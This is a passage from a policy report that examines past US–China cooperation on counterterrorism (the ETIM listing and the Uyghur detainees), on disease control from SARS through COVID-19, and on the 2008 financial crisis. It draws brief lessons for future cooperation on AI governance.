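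American officials had already let Chinese interrogators question these prisoners. The fullest official description is in the Justice Department Inspector General's *Sleep Deprivation or Sleep Disruption*, which relies on one FBI agent's partly second-hand account. A prisoner named Bahtiyar Mahnut claimed that he had been woken every 15 minutes through the night before the Chinese questioned him, had endured cold and had missed at least one meal. The agent understood that either the Chinese or US soldiers acting at their request had done this. He dated the Chinese visit before April 2002, while Kan, citing Amnesty International, puts it in September. If the agent is right, Washington did China this favour months before it listed ETIM.

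The United States would not hand the Uyghur detainees at Guantánamo over to China, because it expected China to mistreat them. It asked more than 100 other countries to take them. In October 2008 a federal judge ordered the government to release the remaining 17 into the United States, but an appeals court overturned the order and Congress barred spending to bring detainees into the country. Robert Gates, the Defense Secretary, told senators that it was hard to persuade other governments to accept men the United States would not accept itself.

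Albania took five of the Uyghur detainees from Guantánamo in 2006, and China demanded their extradition without success. Bermuda took four and Palau six in 2009, Switzerland took two in 2010, and El Salvador took two in 2012. The last three went to Slovakia at the end of 2013, about a decade after the Pentagon first judged that most of the group could be released.

### One word with two meanings

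The two governments could agree to fight "terrorism" because neither had to accept the other's idea of what it meant. That agreement then helped Beijing justify repression at home, in four steps:

1. Both governments voted for UN resolutions that condemned terrorism without defining it.
2. Each applied its own definition. The US order under which Washington listed ETIM covers dangerous acts meant to intimidate civilians or coerce a government. Chinese officials grouped terrorism with separatism and religious extremism as "three evil forces", which can include people who have never hurt anyone.
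3. The United States and the UN listed one Uyghur group. This gave Beijing outside confirmation that Uyghur terrorism existed and had links to al-Qaeda.
4. Beijing used the label much more widely. Its 2003 list of terrorist organisations included a youth congress and an information centre. In 2009 it linked Rebiya Kadeer, an exiled Uyghur leader whom Bush had received at the White House, to terrorism.

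China also applied the word "terrorism" selectively. Officials did not use it for the 1997 bombings in Beijing, or in 2009, when an unemployed man set fire to a bus in Sichuan province and 28 people died. The man had a Han name, which suggests that he belonged to China's ethnic majority.

In October 2001 Bush warned Jiang that the war on terrorism "must never be an excuse to persecute minorities". But the warning carried less weight once the United States had endorsed part of China's case, and Beijing could accuse Washington of double standards when it refused to endorse the rest. A US–China agreement against the misuse of AI by terrorists or criminals could run into the same problem.

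China was already cracking down in Xinjiang before the US listing. It began a "Strike Hard" campaign against crime and separatism in 1996 and crushed protests in the Xinjiang town of Yining in 1997. Its legislature widened the criminal law on terrorism in December 2001, as Amnesty International's *Anti-terrorism legislation and repression in XUAR* (2002) describes, eight months before Armitage's announcement. Within days of the listing, Uyghur groups and human rights advocates said it had left China free to crack down, RFE/RL (2002) reported. The listing made the existing policy easier to defend abroad, and Clarke (2008) argues in *China's War on Terror in Xinjiang* that it also did much to obscure what was happening in the region.

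### The violence and the camps

China did face serious violence. In July 2009, Uyghurs and Han Chinese attacked each other in riots in Urumqi that left 192 people dead, according to figures Kan cites. In 2014, attackers with knives killed 31 people at a railway station in Kunming, in the south-west. *The Fight Against Terrorism and Extremism and Human Rights Protection in Xinjiang* (2019), from China's State Council Information Office, calls terrorism a common enemy and gives top priority to prevention.

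China's efforts to prevent terrorism came to include mass detention. Rights groups say that China forced more than a million Uyghurs into camps, while Beijing disputes the number and calls the camps vocational centres, according to DW's *US removes China-condemned group from terror list* (2020). The UN human rights office examined Chinese official documents, satellite images and interviews with former detainees, and concluded in August 2022 that the detentions may amount to crimes against humanity. It also criticised Chinese law's vague definitions of "terrorism" and "extremism", which let officials treat ordinary religious practice as a warning sign.

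### Washington removes the label

On 20 October 2020 Mike Pompeo, the Secretary of State, removed ETIM from the immigration list. A spokesperson said there had been no credible evidence for more than a decade that the group still existed. That explanation fits badly with the US government's own actions. The Treasury sanctioned the group's leader in April 2009, and in February 2018 US forces in Afghanistan announced air strikes on camps that they said ETIM used. Militants calling themselves the Turkistan Islamic Party were still active too. The UN and the US government had treated that name as an alias for ETIM, though the Council on Foreign Relations' *East Turkestan Islamic Movement (ETIM)* records doubts about whether the party came from Xinjiang.

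By 2020, relations with Beijing were at their worst in decades, which suggests that politics mattered in that year's decision, as it probably had in 2002. China's foreign ministry told Washington to "stop backpedaling on international counter-terrorism cooperation". Uyghur campaigners called the decision long overdue.

Pompeo's order, the State Department's *In the Matter of the Designation of the Eastern Turkistan Islamic Movement* (2020), applied only to the immigration list. The UN listing that both governments had requested was still on the Security Council's website in April 2024 and is the most visible remnant of the cooperation. It is unclear how much intelligence the two countries still share.

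### Did the cooperation pass the four tests?

Outsiders can confirm that the cooperation changed behaviour modestly, since the FBI opened its office and American customs officers went to work in Shanghai. The public record does not show whether any of this stopped an attack, and in 2007 a senior FBI official was still asking China for "more information" on terrorism.

The cooperation also survived a change of administration. In July 2009, Barack Obama called for intelligence-sharing to continue, and a few weeks later the head of Chinese military intelligence reportedly visited Washington, even though the Urumqi riots had just renewed the two governments' dispute over Uyghurs.

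Cooperation on terrorism helped repair relations after the Hainan collision. But when relations broke down again in 2020, the United States withdrew some of the recognition that China had wanted most.

The record on the last test is mixed. China agreed to port screening almost a year after the ETIM listing, so it did not stop cooperating once it had that concession. But it cooperated less as Washington refused further requests and American troops stayed in Central Asia. In July 2005 China joined Russia and four Central Asian states in calling for a deadline for American forces to leave the region, and it later turned down the Pentagon's help with security for the 2008 Olympics.

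## Why did health cooperation grow after SARS and fail in COVID-19?

Health cooperation grew after 2003 because hiding the SARS epidemic had hurt China badly and the United States had training and laboratory skills to offer. For about a decade, American epidemiologists worked inside China's disease-control agency and China shared flu viruses with American laboratories. Both governments then let these arrangements shrink, and little remained when COVID-19 appeared in late 2019. Once the disease spread abroad, any question about its origin was also an accusation, and blame soon replaced joint work.

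### The SARS cover-up

Severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS) is a pneumonia that spread from southern China to much of the world in 2003. The first known patient fell ill in Guangdong province in November 2002. On 27 January 2003, investigators sent provincial health officials a report marked "top secret", which went unopened for three days because nobody with the authority to open it was available. Chinese law made any outbreak a state secret until the health ministry announced it, so Guangdong could not warn other provinces or neighbouring Hong Kong. The political scientist Yanzhong Huang reconstructs these events in the Institute of Medicine's *Learning from SARS* (2004).

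Local officials also hid the disease from their superiors. Beijing's city government concealed the size of its outbreak from the Communist Party's leaders, and military hospitals in the capital kept their figures from the health ministry. The World Health Organization (WHO) heard of the disease in February from an unofficial source. It asked the Chinese government, which replied that the outbreak was under control.

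On 2 April the WHO advised travellers to stay away from Guangdong and Hong Kong, the first such warning in its 55-year history. Guangdong let a WHO team in the next day. The following week *Time* published an email in which Jiang Yanyong, a retired military surgeon, accused the health minister of lying about the number of cases. On 20 April the government dismissed the minister and Beijing's mayor, and reported nine times as many cases in the capital as it had the day before.

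SARS infected more than 5,300 people in China and killed 349. *China's Engagement with Global Health Diplomacy* (Chan, Chen and Xu, 2010) cites an estimate that it cost the country $6.1 billion, or 0.5 per cent of its GDP. The government nearly doubled its spending on public health between 2002 and 2006. In April 2004 it opened an online system that let hospitals report infections to the national authorities without waiting for local officials. According to *Appraisal of China's Response to the Outbreak of COVID-19*, the system cost 730 million yuan, and 98 per cent of health facilities at county level and above were using it ten years later.

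Huang doubted this would be enough. Officials still answered to their superiors rather than to the public, and those who feared for their jobs might well lie about an outbreak. He thought the same kind of cover-up was likely to happen again unless the political system changed.

### What the cooperation consisted of

George W. Bush offered help to Hu Jintao, China's new president, in a telephone call on 27 April 2003. Nine days later the two countries' health ministers agreed to expand training and laboratory work in China and to station more Americans there, according to the US health department's *U.S., China to Increase Collaboration on Infectious Diseases* (2003). Meanwhile the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) lent about 40 staff to the WHO's Beijing office, who entered China on UN papers instead of American official passports. Seligsohn's *The Key Role of Multilateral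 Coordination in the U.S.-China Health Relationship* argues that Chinese leaders found it easier to accept help from an international body than from Washington.

In October 2005 the US and Chinese health departments signed a five-year agreement on emerging infections. It set up regular meetings of ministers, a committee of 11 senior officials and experts, and an office inside China's Center for Disease Control and Prevention (China CDC), according to HHS (2005). They renewed it in 2010 and agreed in December 2014 to renew it again, according to *China and US cooperate in new emerging and re-emerging contagious diseases* (National Health Commission of China, 2014).

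CDC staff in Beijing helped China CDC track diseases and investigate outbreaks. They also supported a two-year course for field epidemiologists, who go to the site of an outbreak to find its source and how it spreads. The CDC counted more than 100 graduates and about 500 outbreak investigations.

The largest joint effort was on influenza. Flu viruses mutate constantly, so each year's vaccine depends on fresh samples from many countries. China matters more than most because so many people there live close to poultry and pigs. American scientists had worked with China's national influenza laboratory since the 1980s. According to *A ten-year China-US laboratory collaboration* (Shu, Song and colleagues, 2019), the laboratory's network grew from 8 laboratories and 31 hospitals in 2000 to 408 laboratories and 554 hospitals by 2014, and the number of flu viruses it isolated annually rose from 3,565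 in 2006 to 28,685 in 2014.

The United States supplied training, methods and some money, but China paid for most of the expansion, including $46 million in 2009. In 2010 the WHO made the Chinese laboratory its sixth collaborating centre for influenza, a status that Chinese scientists could use to argue for funds at home. In return for its help, the United States got better information for its vaccines and a better chance of early warning.

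Cooperation was patchy even in its best years. When H5N1 bird flu returned in 2004 and 2005, China CDC reported human cases promptly, but the agriculture authorities missed outbreaks among birds and the WHO did not get the bird samples it needed. American officials told Congress that China was "uncooperative" on this point.

### H1N1, H7N9 and Ebola

H1N1 swine flu, which emerged in North America in 2009, reversed the usual flow of information. The CDC sent China the virus's genetic sequence, and Chinese scientists used it to make test kits for laboratories across the country and gave kits to 13 other countries. But China's government quarantined travellers from Mexico, and the WHO asked it to explain why.

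A harder test came in 2013, when people in eastern China caught H7N9, a bird flu new to humans. This time the outbreak was in China, so its government would take any blame. China reported the first case to the WHO on 31 March, within a week of its national laboratory receiving the specimen. It shared the virus with foreign laboratories and in April admitted an international team that included Americans. Two CDC epidemiologists also came to help analyse the data. Shu and colleagues work for the two agencies and are judging their own programme, but this response differed greatly from the one to SARS ten years earlier, when outside experts reached Guangdong more than four months after the first case.

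When Ebola broke out in West Africa in 2014, the US and China extended their cooperation to the region. Both sent medical teams, which worked together in Sierra Leone, and both later helped found an African disease-control agency. The agency project also exposed growing mistrust. American officials told Seligsohn that they had begun to suspect China of wanting African samples to track people by their DNA. She found no evidence that it had done so.

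### The drawdown

The 2005 agreement on emerging infections lapsed in 2017, after the two sides failed to settle new terms. In 2018 China withheld samples of H7N9, a virus it had shared freely five years earlier, despite repeated requests from American officials. That April it also began to require foreign researchers' data to pass through government centres first.

The CDC's Beijing office was shrinking too. Taylor (2020), in *U.S. slashed CDC staff inside China prior to coronavirus outbreak*, reported for Reuters that it had fallen from about 47 people to about 14. The CDC later gave a breakdown to Greenberg (2020), in *Under Donald Trump, key CDC US staff in China fell to 0*:

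| | Before the cuts | December 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole office | 8 Americans, 39 Chinese | 3 Americans, 11 Chinese |
| Outbreak detection and training | 4 Americans, 10 Chinese | no Americans, 5 Chinese |
| HIV/AIDS | 1 American, 10 Chinese | none |

Taylor dates the higher figure to January 2017, when Trump took office, but Greenberg dates it to March 2019, which would mean that the office lost most of its staff within nine months. Both reports rely on staff counts from the CDC's website, which may have been out of date.

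Linda Quick, an American epidemiologist, held one of the lost posts. She worked inside China CDC and helped train the people it sent to outbreaks. She left in July 2019, months before COVID-19 emerged, after learning that her job would end in September, according to KFF Health News' *Trump Administration Eliminated CDC Position Intended To Detect Disease Outbreaks In China* (2020).

American officials gave several reasons for the cuts. The CDC said it had ended Quick's post because of China's "excellent technical capability". Congress had funded the outbreak programme from about $600 million it voted after Ebola, and that money ran out in 2019. The US aid agency closed its Beijing office, complaining that it had lost access to Chinese officials. An American official who had worked in China told Taylor that the White House thought these programmes benefited China but not the United States.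 China's embassy declined to comment, but Beijing needed American help less than it had in 2003, partly because the earlier help had worked.

People who know the programme disagree about whether the cuts mattered. One person who watched the withdrawal thought it might have made the catastrophe more likely. Tom Frieden, who ran the CDC under Obama, said a larger staff might have got information sooner. Scott McNabb, a former CDC epidemiologist, blamed Chinese censorship and said "the problem was China".

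McNabb is probably right about the first days. An American in Beijing would have learned of the outbreak from China CDC, and the heads of the two agencies were already talking by 3 January. The lost staff might have made more difference later that month, when US officials needed to know how easily the virus spread and few of them could ask a Chinese colleague in private. Asking could have given them some extra days to prepare, but nobody can show that they would have used the time.

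### January and February 2020

- 28 December 2019: A laboratory in Beijing submitted a nearly complete genome of the virus to a public American database. The database's staff asked for missing details, received none and did not publish it.
- 30–31 December: A doctor in Wuhan warned colleagues about a new respiratory disease, and local officials later accused him of spreading rumours. On the 31st the WHO's Beijing office spotted a notice about the outbreak on the Wuhan government's website.
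- 1–3 January 2020: The WHO asked Beijing for information. The directors of the two CDCs spoke by telephone. China's health commission told laboratories to hand over or destroy their samples, an order that Beijing later defended as a safety measure.
- 6 January: Robert Redfield, the CDC's director, sent China CDC an offer of help.
- 11 January: Chinese scientists published the genome.
- 14 January: China's health minister told provincial officials in a private teleconference that this was the gravest challenge since SARS.
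- 20 January: The government confirmed in public that the virus passed from person to person.
- 22–23 January: By now China was reporting figures regularly to the WHO and had let a WHO team visit Wuhan. It then sealed off the city.
- 31 January: The United States announced that it would bar most foreigners who had recently been in China. Beijing objected.
- 7 February: Trump and Xi talked by telephone about working together against the disease, according to China Focus (2020).
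- Mid-February: A larger WHO mission, with American members, toured China.

China moved much faster than it had over SARS. The published genome was its most useful contribution, because laboratories anywhere could use it to design tests and vaccines without a physical sample of the virus. But for six days after the minister's warning, the government concealed from the public how serious it believed the outbreak to be. Huang had predicted in 2004 that China would repeat its SARS failures. In *China's Public Health Response to the COVID-19 Outbreak*, he concludes that China had become better at detecting and tracking disease, but that the concealment and inaction resembled those of 2003, and that local officials played a larger part in them.

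The US government wanted its own experts in Wuhan and criticised China in February for keeping them out, but it made little use of the access it did have. Seligsohn found few signs that American officials acted on what their expert on the February mission had learned, such as the value of isolating patients in separate fever hospitals. The CDC had also chosen not to use a test that the WHO had developed.

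At first Trump praised China's handling of the outbreak. By March he was calling the disease the "Chinese virus", and a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman had suggested that the US Army brought it to Wuhan. In April Trump suspended American payments to the WHO, which he accused of covering for China, and in July he gave notice that the United States would leave it. Joe Biden reversed that decision in January 2021, before it took effect.

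### The inquiry into the virus's origin

The virus may have passed to people from an animal, perhaps at a Wuhan market that sold live animals, or it may have escaped from a laboratory. The Wuhan Institute of Virology studied bat coronaviruses and received some of its funding from the US government.

In January 2021, a year after the outbreak began, China let a WHO team of ten foreign scientists into Wuhan. The team and its Chinese counterparts judged that the virus was much more likely to have come from an animal than from a laboratory accident, which they considered very unlikely. The WHO's director-general then said that every hypothesis remained open and that the team had struggled to get raw data. In May, Biden gave American intelligence agencies 90 days to investigate, and they reached different conclusions. In July, China rejected the WHO's plan for a second phase, which would have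 included audits of laboratories in Wuhan.

Seligsohn thinks Washington damaged the inquiry into the origin of COVID-19 by demanding a quick answer. Finding where a virus came from can take decades, as it did for HIV, and the United States would have been unlikely to let foreign inspectors into one of its own government laboratories. She also doubts that China was hiding an answer, because the authorities punished over 300 people in Wuhan and the surrounding province, and none of them worked at the Wuhan Institute of Virology.

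The punishments are weak evidence, since a government concealing a laboratory accident would also avoid punishing the laboratory. Seligsohn may be right that Beijing did not know the virus's origin, but it held material that would have helped others investigate. In June 2025 the WHO's advisory group reported that China had still not supplied genetic sequences from early patients or details of safety at the Wuhan laboratories. Most of the group's members favoured an animal origin, but they could not rule out a leak without that material. The CIA had said in January 2025, with low confidence, that a laboratory origin was more likely.

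### Why an outbreak raises questions of sovereignty and fault

Rivals have cooperated on disease in more hostile periods than this one. Jones recalls that Soviet scientists tested a polio vaccine developed by an American on millions of people in the 1950s, and that the superpowers later worked through the WHO to eradicate smallpox. But polio and smallpox were old diseases that existed in many countries, so neither side was held responsible for them. Jones sees SARS as an early sign that an outbreak inside China would be different, because Beijing would treat it as an internal matter.

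A new disease creates this problem in stages. At first, almost all the evidence is in one country's patients, hospitals and laboratories. If that country raises the alarm, it immediately loses trade and travellers, while much of the benefit goes to people elsewhere, who gain time to prepare. Local officials have another reason to keep quiet, because they may lose their jobs over an outbreak that might have died out unnoticed. If the disease spreads, the information that would help other countries fight it also shows who delayed and who lied. Foreign requests for data then look like attempts to assign blame, and in 2020 that was partly their purpose.

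The ozone treaty largely avoided this problem because stations in South Korea and Japan could detect Chinese CFC-11 in the air. No foreign instrument could have detected a cluster of pneumonia cases in Wuhan, and AI incidents may be equally hard to detect from abroad. After SARS, governments strengthened the WHO's rules to require countries to report any outbreak that might threaten others, but the WHO still cannot enter a country without permission.

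The H7N9 outbreak also began in China, and Beijing disclosed it quickly, so the problem can be overcome. But conditions were more favorable then, because the virus did not spread easily between people and so caused no epidemic abroad to provoke resentment. Scientists at China's leading influenza laboratory had the specimen and knew their American colleagues well, and the two governments were on reasonable terms. By 2020, relations had deteriorated, and COVID-19 was far more contagious.

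The least intrusive work lasted longest. Investigating an outbreak in a country implies that it may have something to hide, so it is a more sensitive task than helping to build laboratories, which flatters the host. When American experts needed to investigate, they usually went as members of a WHO team, and even then they might see little. In 1998 a team that included CDC staff went to southern China to look for the source of H5N1. The live-bird markets were shut, and the team watched a video of a modern poultry farm instead.

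### After the American exit from the WHO

The United States has now left the WHO, through which its experts had most often entered China during outbreaks. On his first day back in office, in January 2025, Trump ordered a second withdrawal, citing the WHO's handling of COVID-19 and China's much smaller dues. It took effect a year later. In May 2025 China promised the WHO $500 million over five years.

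That same month the WHO's members adopted a pandemic agreement, without American participation. Under its central bargain, countries would quickly share dangerous viruses and their genetic sequences. In return, drug companies that joined the scheme would offer the WHO about a fifth of the vaccines, drugs and tests they made in a pandemic, at least half of that as a donation. Members gave themselves until May 2026 to complete an annex setting out the details, and countries cannot sign the agreement until the annex is adopted. Even then, the agreement would bind the United States only if it chose to join.

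Direct contact between the two governments has shrunk but survives in places. The directors of the two CDCs resumed their annual meeting in January 2022, after a five-year gap. Seligsohn's *Broken China-US relations put the world's health at risk* reports that later that year the United States still had a health attaché and a large drug-safety office in Beijing. In December 2024 the governments renewed their 1979 agreement on science and technology for five years, but narrowed it to basic research. Even so, *Why US-China health and drugs cooperation must top Trump-Xi agenda* (Huang, 2025) describes health cooperation as stuck in a "years-long impasse".

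### How health cooperation does on the four tests

The cooperation helped China identify new flu viruses and report outbreaks sooner. The number of laboratories that could identify a new flu virus rose from a handful to about 400, and China reported H7N9 within days, whereas it had hidden SARS for months. American help was only part of the cause, because China had its own reasons to act after SARS and paid most of the cost.

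Health cooperation continued smoothly from Bush to Obama but did not survive the change to Trump. Trust had begun to fade in Obama's last years, but most of the damage came after 2017, when the agreement lapsed and the staff left. Biden restored only a little of what was lost.

Health cooperation also failed to survive a crisis in the wider relationship. The trade war had already weakened it, and COVID-19 then became another source of conflict between the two countries. Ozone cooperation, which was backed by a treaty and a common fund, survived the same years largely intact. The health programme depended on a renewable agreement and on staff whom Washington could recall.

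China kept the laboratories and the reporting system after American support dwindled, so it had come to want them for itself. But it became less willing to share viruses. By 2018 it could analyse H7N9 without help from the US CDC in Atlanta, and American laboratories could no longer get samples of the virus.

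## Did joint action in the 2008 financial crisis outlast the crisis?

The United States and China worked together fairly well for about two years in response to the financial crisis of 2008, although it began on Wall Street and China could have blamed the United States. By contrast, when COVID-19 spread from China, the quarrel over blame ended most of their joint work on health. In the financial crisis, both countries were losing money quickly, and neither could hurt the other without hurting itself. Cooperation weakened in 2010, when China had recovered and the United States had not, and their regular economic talks ended in 2017.

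### What tied the two economies together

For years China had sold far more to the United States than it bought from it, and China's central bank put many of the resulting dollars into American bonds. By mid-2008 China held about $1.2 trillion of American securities, mostly debt of the US government or of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two companies that bought home loans from banks so that the banks could lend again. Investors assumed that Washington would rescue the two companies if they failed, but no law required it to.

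China also depended on foreign customers. Its exports were worth about a third of its GDP and fell by 16 per cent in 2009. That February, a senior Chinese official said that about 20 million migrant workers had lost their jobs.

China's bonds gave it power over the United States that it could not easily use. If China held $500 billion of the mortgage companies' bonds and quickly sold $100 billion of them, driving the price down by 10 per cent, it would lose $40 billion on the bonds it kept, as well as money on the sale. Mortgage rates would also rise, and Americans would buy fewer Chinese goods.

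### The Russian proposal

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac lost heavily as American house prices fell. Henry Paulson, the US Treasury Secretary, called Chinese Vice-Premier Wang Qishan and the governor of China's central bank to ask that China not sell its American bonds. According to a column in The Japan Times (2015), they replied, "We won't sell, but we also won't buy until others begin to do so."

Paulson says that in August 2008, while he was in Beijing for the Olympics, he learned that Russia had asked China to join it in selling large amounts of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac bonds to force the US government into an emergency bailout. He says China refused. UPI's *Paulson ties Russia to Fannie-Freddie plot* (2010) reports that his memoir suggests Russia made the request after it went to war with Georgia, an American ally.

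The evidence for this story is thin. Paulson told the BBC that he heard it from one senior person, whom he would not name (quoted in TheBlaze, 2014). China's foreign ministry denied ever discussing such a sale with another country, according to HousingWire's *China denies discussing dumping US mortgage bonds*. Jones describes a more ambitious Russian plan to end the dollar's role as the world's main reserve currency, whereas Paulson's version concerns only the mortgage companies' bonds.

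Steil and Walker calculate in *The Dangers of Debt* that China sold nearly $50 billion of the bonds between June and December 2008, while Russia sold $170 billion over the year. China's sales were roughly a tenth of its holdings, which looks more like an attempt to reduce risk than an attack.

In September the US government took control of both companies. Their shareholders lost almost everything, but their bondholders lost nothing, partly because so many of them were Chinese, according to the journalist David Wessel, quoted in the blog Future of Capitalism (2012). This was the closest the two governments came to a bargain, with China keeping most of its bonds and the United States making sure they were paid. But Washington had another strong reason to protect the bonds, because American financial firms used them as security for short-term loans.

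China was less willing to put in new money. After the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed on 15 September, Morgan Stanley looked likely to follow. Paulson's team prepared George W. Bush to call Hu Jintao, China's president, about Morgan Stanley, but "the Chinese pulled back", Paulson recalled in the Miller Center's *Financial Crisis of 2008 Oral History*. A Japanese bank invested instead. Paulson also doubted that any leader could persuade another to act against what the other saw as his country's interest. He was talking about Britain, a much closer ally, which had refused to let Barclays buy Lehman.

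### What each government did

In October 2008 Congress approved $700 billion to rescue American banks, and in February 2009 it passed a stimulus of about $790 billion. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, also lent dollars abroad through currency swaps, which work in three steps:

1. The Federal Reserve gives a foreign central bank dollars and takes the same value of that bank's currency as security.
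2. The foreign central bank lends the dollars to its own commercial banks, which have debts in dollars and cannot borrow them elsewhere.
3. The two central banks later reverse the exchange at the original rate, and the Federal Reserve earns interest.

The swaps went to Europe, Canada, Brazil, Mexico, South Korea and others, but not to China, which had no shortage of dollars because of its huge reserves.

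On 9 November 2008 China announced a two-year stimulus of 4 trillion yuan (about $586 billion, or 13 per cent of its GDP) for railways, housing and other projects. The central government promised to pay less than a third and left most of the rest to local governments and state banks.

Six days later the leaders of the Group of Twenty (G20), which includes China, met in Washington. They promised not to raise new barriers to trade or investment for 12 months. In April 2009 they agreed to triple the resources of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries in financial trouble, to $750 billion. That September they named the G20 their main forum for economic cooperation.

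### Would either government have acted without the other?

Governments cooperate when each changes its policy because it expects the others to change theirs. Most of the spending in 2008 seems instead to have been what each government already wanted, and their interests happened to match. The United States rescued its banks because they were failing. China announced its stimulus because its factories were closing, and did so before the G20 leaders had met.

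The case for real coordination is stronger on trade. When a government spends $100 to create jobs, some of the money goes on imports, so the government takes on all the debt while foreigners get part of the benefit. That tempts it to favour domestic suppliers or raise tariffs. Its trading partners then retaliate, as they did in the 1930s, and everyone ends up poorer. Each government has more reason to avoid such measures if it believes the others will too, and the G20 pledge probably helped create that belief.

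### Did the system work?

The best-known defence of the joint response is by the political scientist Daniel Drezner. Drezner (2014), in *The System Worked*, compares the crisis with the Great Depression. World trade and industrial output fell faster at first than they had after 1929, but recovered much better:

| Four years after the crisis began | Great Depression | 2008 crisis |
|---|---|---|
| World industrial output | about a third below its earlier level | 10 per cent above |
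| World trade | 25 per cent below | more than 5 per cent above |

Some G20 members broke their promise on trade, but new barriers affected less than 0.8 per cent of world trade in the year after the worst of the crisis. Drezner finds that the United States, the European Union and China followed World Trade Organization (WTO) rules most closely. He also argues that governments cooperated even where their interests differed. Germany disliked stimulus spending but enacted the world's third-largest package, and European governments gave up some of their influence in the IMF.

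In Boston Review, a reviewer of Drezner's later book agrees that the world avoided another depression but gives international institutions much less of the credit. The reviewer thinks the WTO probably mattered, while the IMF and the G20 did little, and credits mostly improvised national measures, above all the bank rescue and the Federal Reserve's swaps. The scholar Eric Helleiner takes a similar view of the swaps and says the G20 mostly encouraged countries to do what they already wanted to do.

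I think the reviewer is right about the rescue and Drezner is right about trade. Both consider China's behaviour constructive, but much of China's contribution was restraint, which its own exposure gave it good reason to show without being asked.

### How the cooperation faded

China recovered faster than the United States, and the two governments began to want different things. China had stopped letting its currency, the renminbi, rise against the dollar in mid-2008. Many in Congress believed this kept Chinese goods unfairly cheap and wanted to retaliate. In April 2010 Timothy Geithner, Paulson's successor, argued that G20 meetings were a better way to press China. Barack Obama wrote to the other G20 leaders about exchange rates in June, and three days later China's central bank promised more flexibility. The renminbi rose by about 5 per cent a year over the next two years. Drezner counts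 this as a success for the G20, because neither China's government nor its exporters had wanted a stronger currency.

The two governments did worse on the wider problem of China's large trade surplus and America's large deficit. In October 2010 Geithner proposed that countries limit their surpluses and deficits, and officials discussed a ceiling of 4 per cent of GDP. China rejected the proposal. By then finance ministers were accusing one another of waging "currency wars", and the agreement on stimulus had broken down too.

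The United States was slow to carry out its side of another agreement. In 2010 the IMF's members approved a reform that would give China the third-largest share of votes. It could not take effect without American approval, which Congress withheld until December 2015. Meanwhile, China founded its own development bank, the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, and the United States urged its allies not to join.

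### The economic dialogues

The two governments had started regular high-level economic talks in 2006, before the crisis. Paulson, who led the American side, later credited them with progress on China's currency, air travel and product safety. In 2009 Obama and Hu combined the economic talks with talks on security to form the Strategic and Economic Dialogue, which met every year until 2016. Donald Trump's first administration replaced it with four narrower dialogues. The economic dialogue met once, in July 2017, without producing a joint statement, and the trade war began the next year.

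Joe Biden's administration revived regular contact with China in September 2023 through two working groups, one on economic policy and one on finance. The finance group prepared for another crisis, and in August 2024 the two sides agreed whom to contact in a financial emergency. The groups lapsed after Trump returned to office in January 2025.

In May 2026 Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a Board of Trade and a Board of Investment. The Board of Trade would manage trade in "non-sensitive" goods, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, but neither government said which goods those were. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) noted that the leaders had barely explained how the boards would differ from earlier dialogues.

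The Board of Trade held its first meeting by video on 13 November. Its main business is a plan for each country to cut tariffs on about $30 billion of the other's goods. More than 90 per cent of the goods would return to normal tariff rates, according to Fakti.bg's *US and China discuss tariffs ahead of Trump–Xi meeting* (2026). The Straits Times' *China, US discuss tariffs, farm trade ahead of Xi-Trump meeting* (2026) reports that the plan was not yet final in mid-November, and that China wanted the United States to carry it out before China bought more American farm goods. China had agreed to buy $17 billion of farm goods a year through 2028, but its purchases of farm goods other than soybeans were heading for a seven-year low. Six days after the first meeting, Trump said the board had already brought "greater balance to a very lopsided relationship", according to The Straits Times. Anews'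 *China, US hold 1st farm trade talks under Board of Trade* (2026) reports that a working group on agriculture met in Beijing later that month.

The board exists to settle trade disputes between the two countries, whereas the lapsed finance group had begun preparing for a financial crisis.

### Why it was quick and why it stopped

In 2008 both countries suffered immediate losses. These were easy to measure, because figures for share prices, export orders and job losses appeared within days or weeks. Neither government had to persuade the other that the danger was real or wait for experts to agree. Jones adds that the two countries were on fairly good terms, and that central banks could act quickly and largely out of public view, which left little time for political opposition.

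The reason to cooperate weakened as the losses from the crisis shrank. The losses also became less equal, with the rich economies growing by an average of 0.5 per cent a year between 2008 and 2012 while the rest of the world grew by 5.2 per cent. In the problems that remained, such as the value of the renminbi, a gain for the United States or China could look like a loss for the other.

Drezner rejects the idea that a shared sense of crisis explains the cooperation, because the Great Depression was also a crisis, yet governments did not cooperate for long. He gives more weight to American financial power and to broad agreement among economists that open trade was worth keeping. His objection shows that shared losses are not enough to make governments cooperate, but it does not explain why US–China cooperation weakened just as the two countries' losses eased. Both governments needed a reason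 to act, the means to act, and rough agreement on what to do. Warnings about losing control of AI mostly concern future losses that nobody can yet measure, so they give governments a weaker reason to act.

### The four tests

The response measurably changed behaviour. Both governments spent heavily and trade stayed open, although much of the spending would have happened anyway.

The cooperation continued when Obama succeeded Bush in the middle of the crisis, but it ended after Trump took office in 2017. That March, the G20's finance ministers dropped their usual promise to resist protectionism because the Trump administration objected. Trump then let the US–China economic dialogue lapse and put tariffs on Chinese goods.

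Economic cooperation also broke down when the wider relationship was in crisis, although in this case the crisis was itself an economic dispute. When markets seized up again in March 2020, the Federal Reserve quickly revived its swap lines with other central banks, again excluding China's. The two governments mostly acted separately.

China's main political reward was a larger role in economic institutions. It gained a seat at the G20 leaders' summits in 2008 but waited more than five years for the additional IMF votes it had been promised. During that wait it let its currency rise and stayed in the IMF, so its cooperation did not depend on prompt reward. But it also set up a rival to the Western-led development banks, which gave it an alternative if Washington broke its word again.

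## What remains of US–China work on nuclear security?

By 2026 the United States and China had almost no official contact on nuclear security. A training centre they set up together near Beijing is still open, and experts from the two countries meet there unofficially. Exchanges between their weapons laboratories collapsed in 1999 over accusations of spying. The two governments later worked together to remove bomb-grade uranium from reactors in Ghana and Nigeria.

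Nuclear security means keeping nuclear weapons and material away from thieves and terrorists, while arms control limits the weapons governments hold. A government can guard its uranium better without giving up any warheads, so rivals should find it easier to cooperate on nuclear security than on arms control. That cooperation can still expose secrets, because an accurate count of a country's weapons material shows roughly how many weapons it could build.

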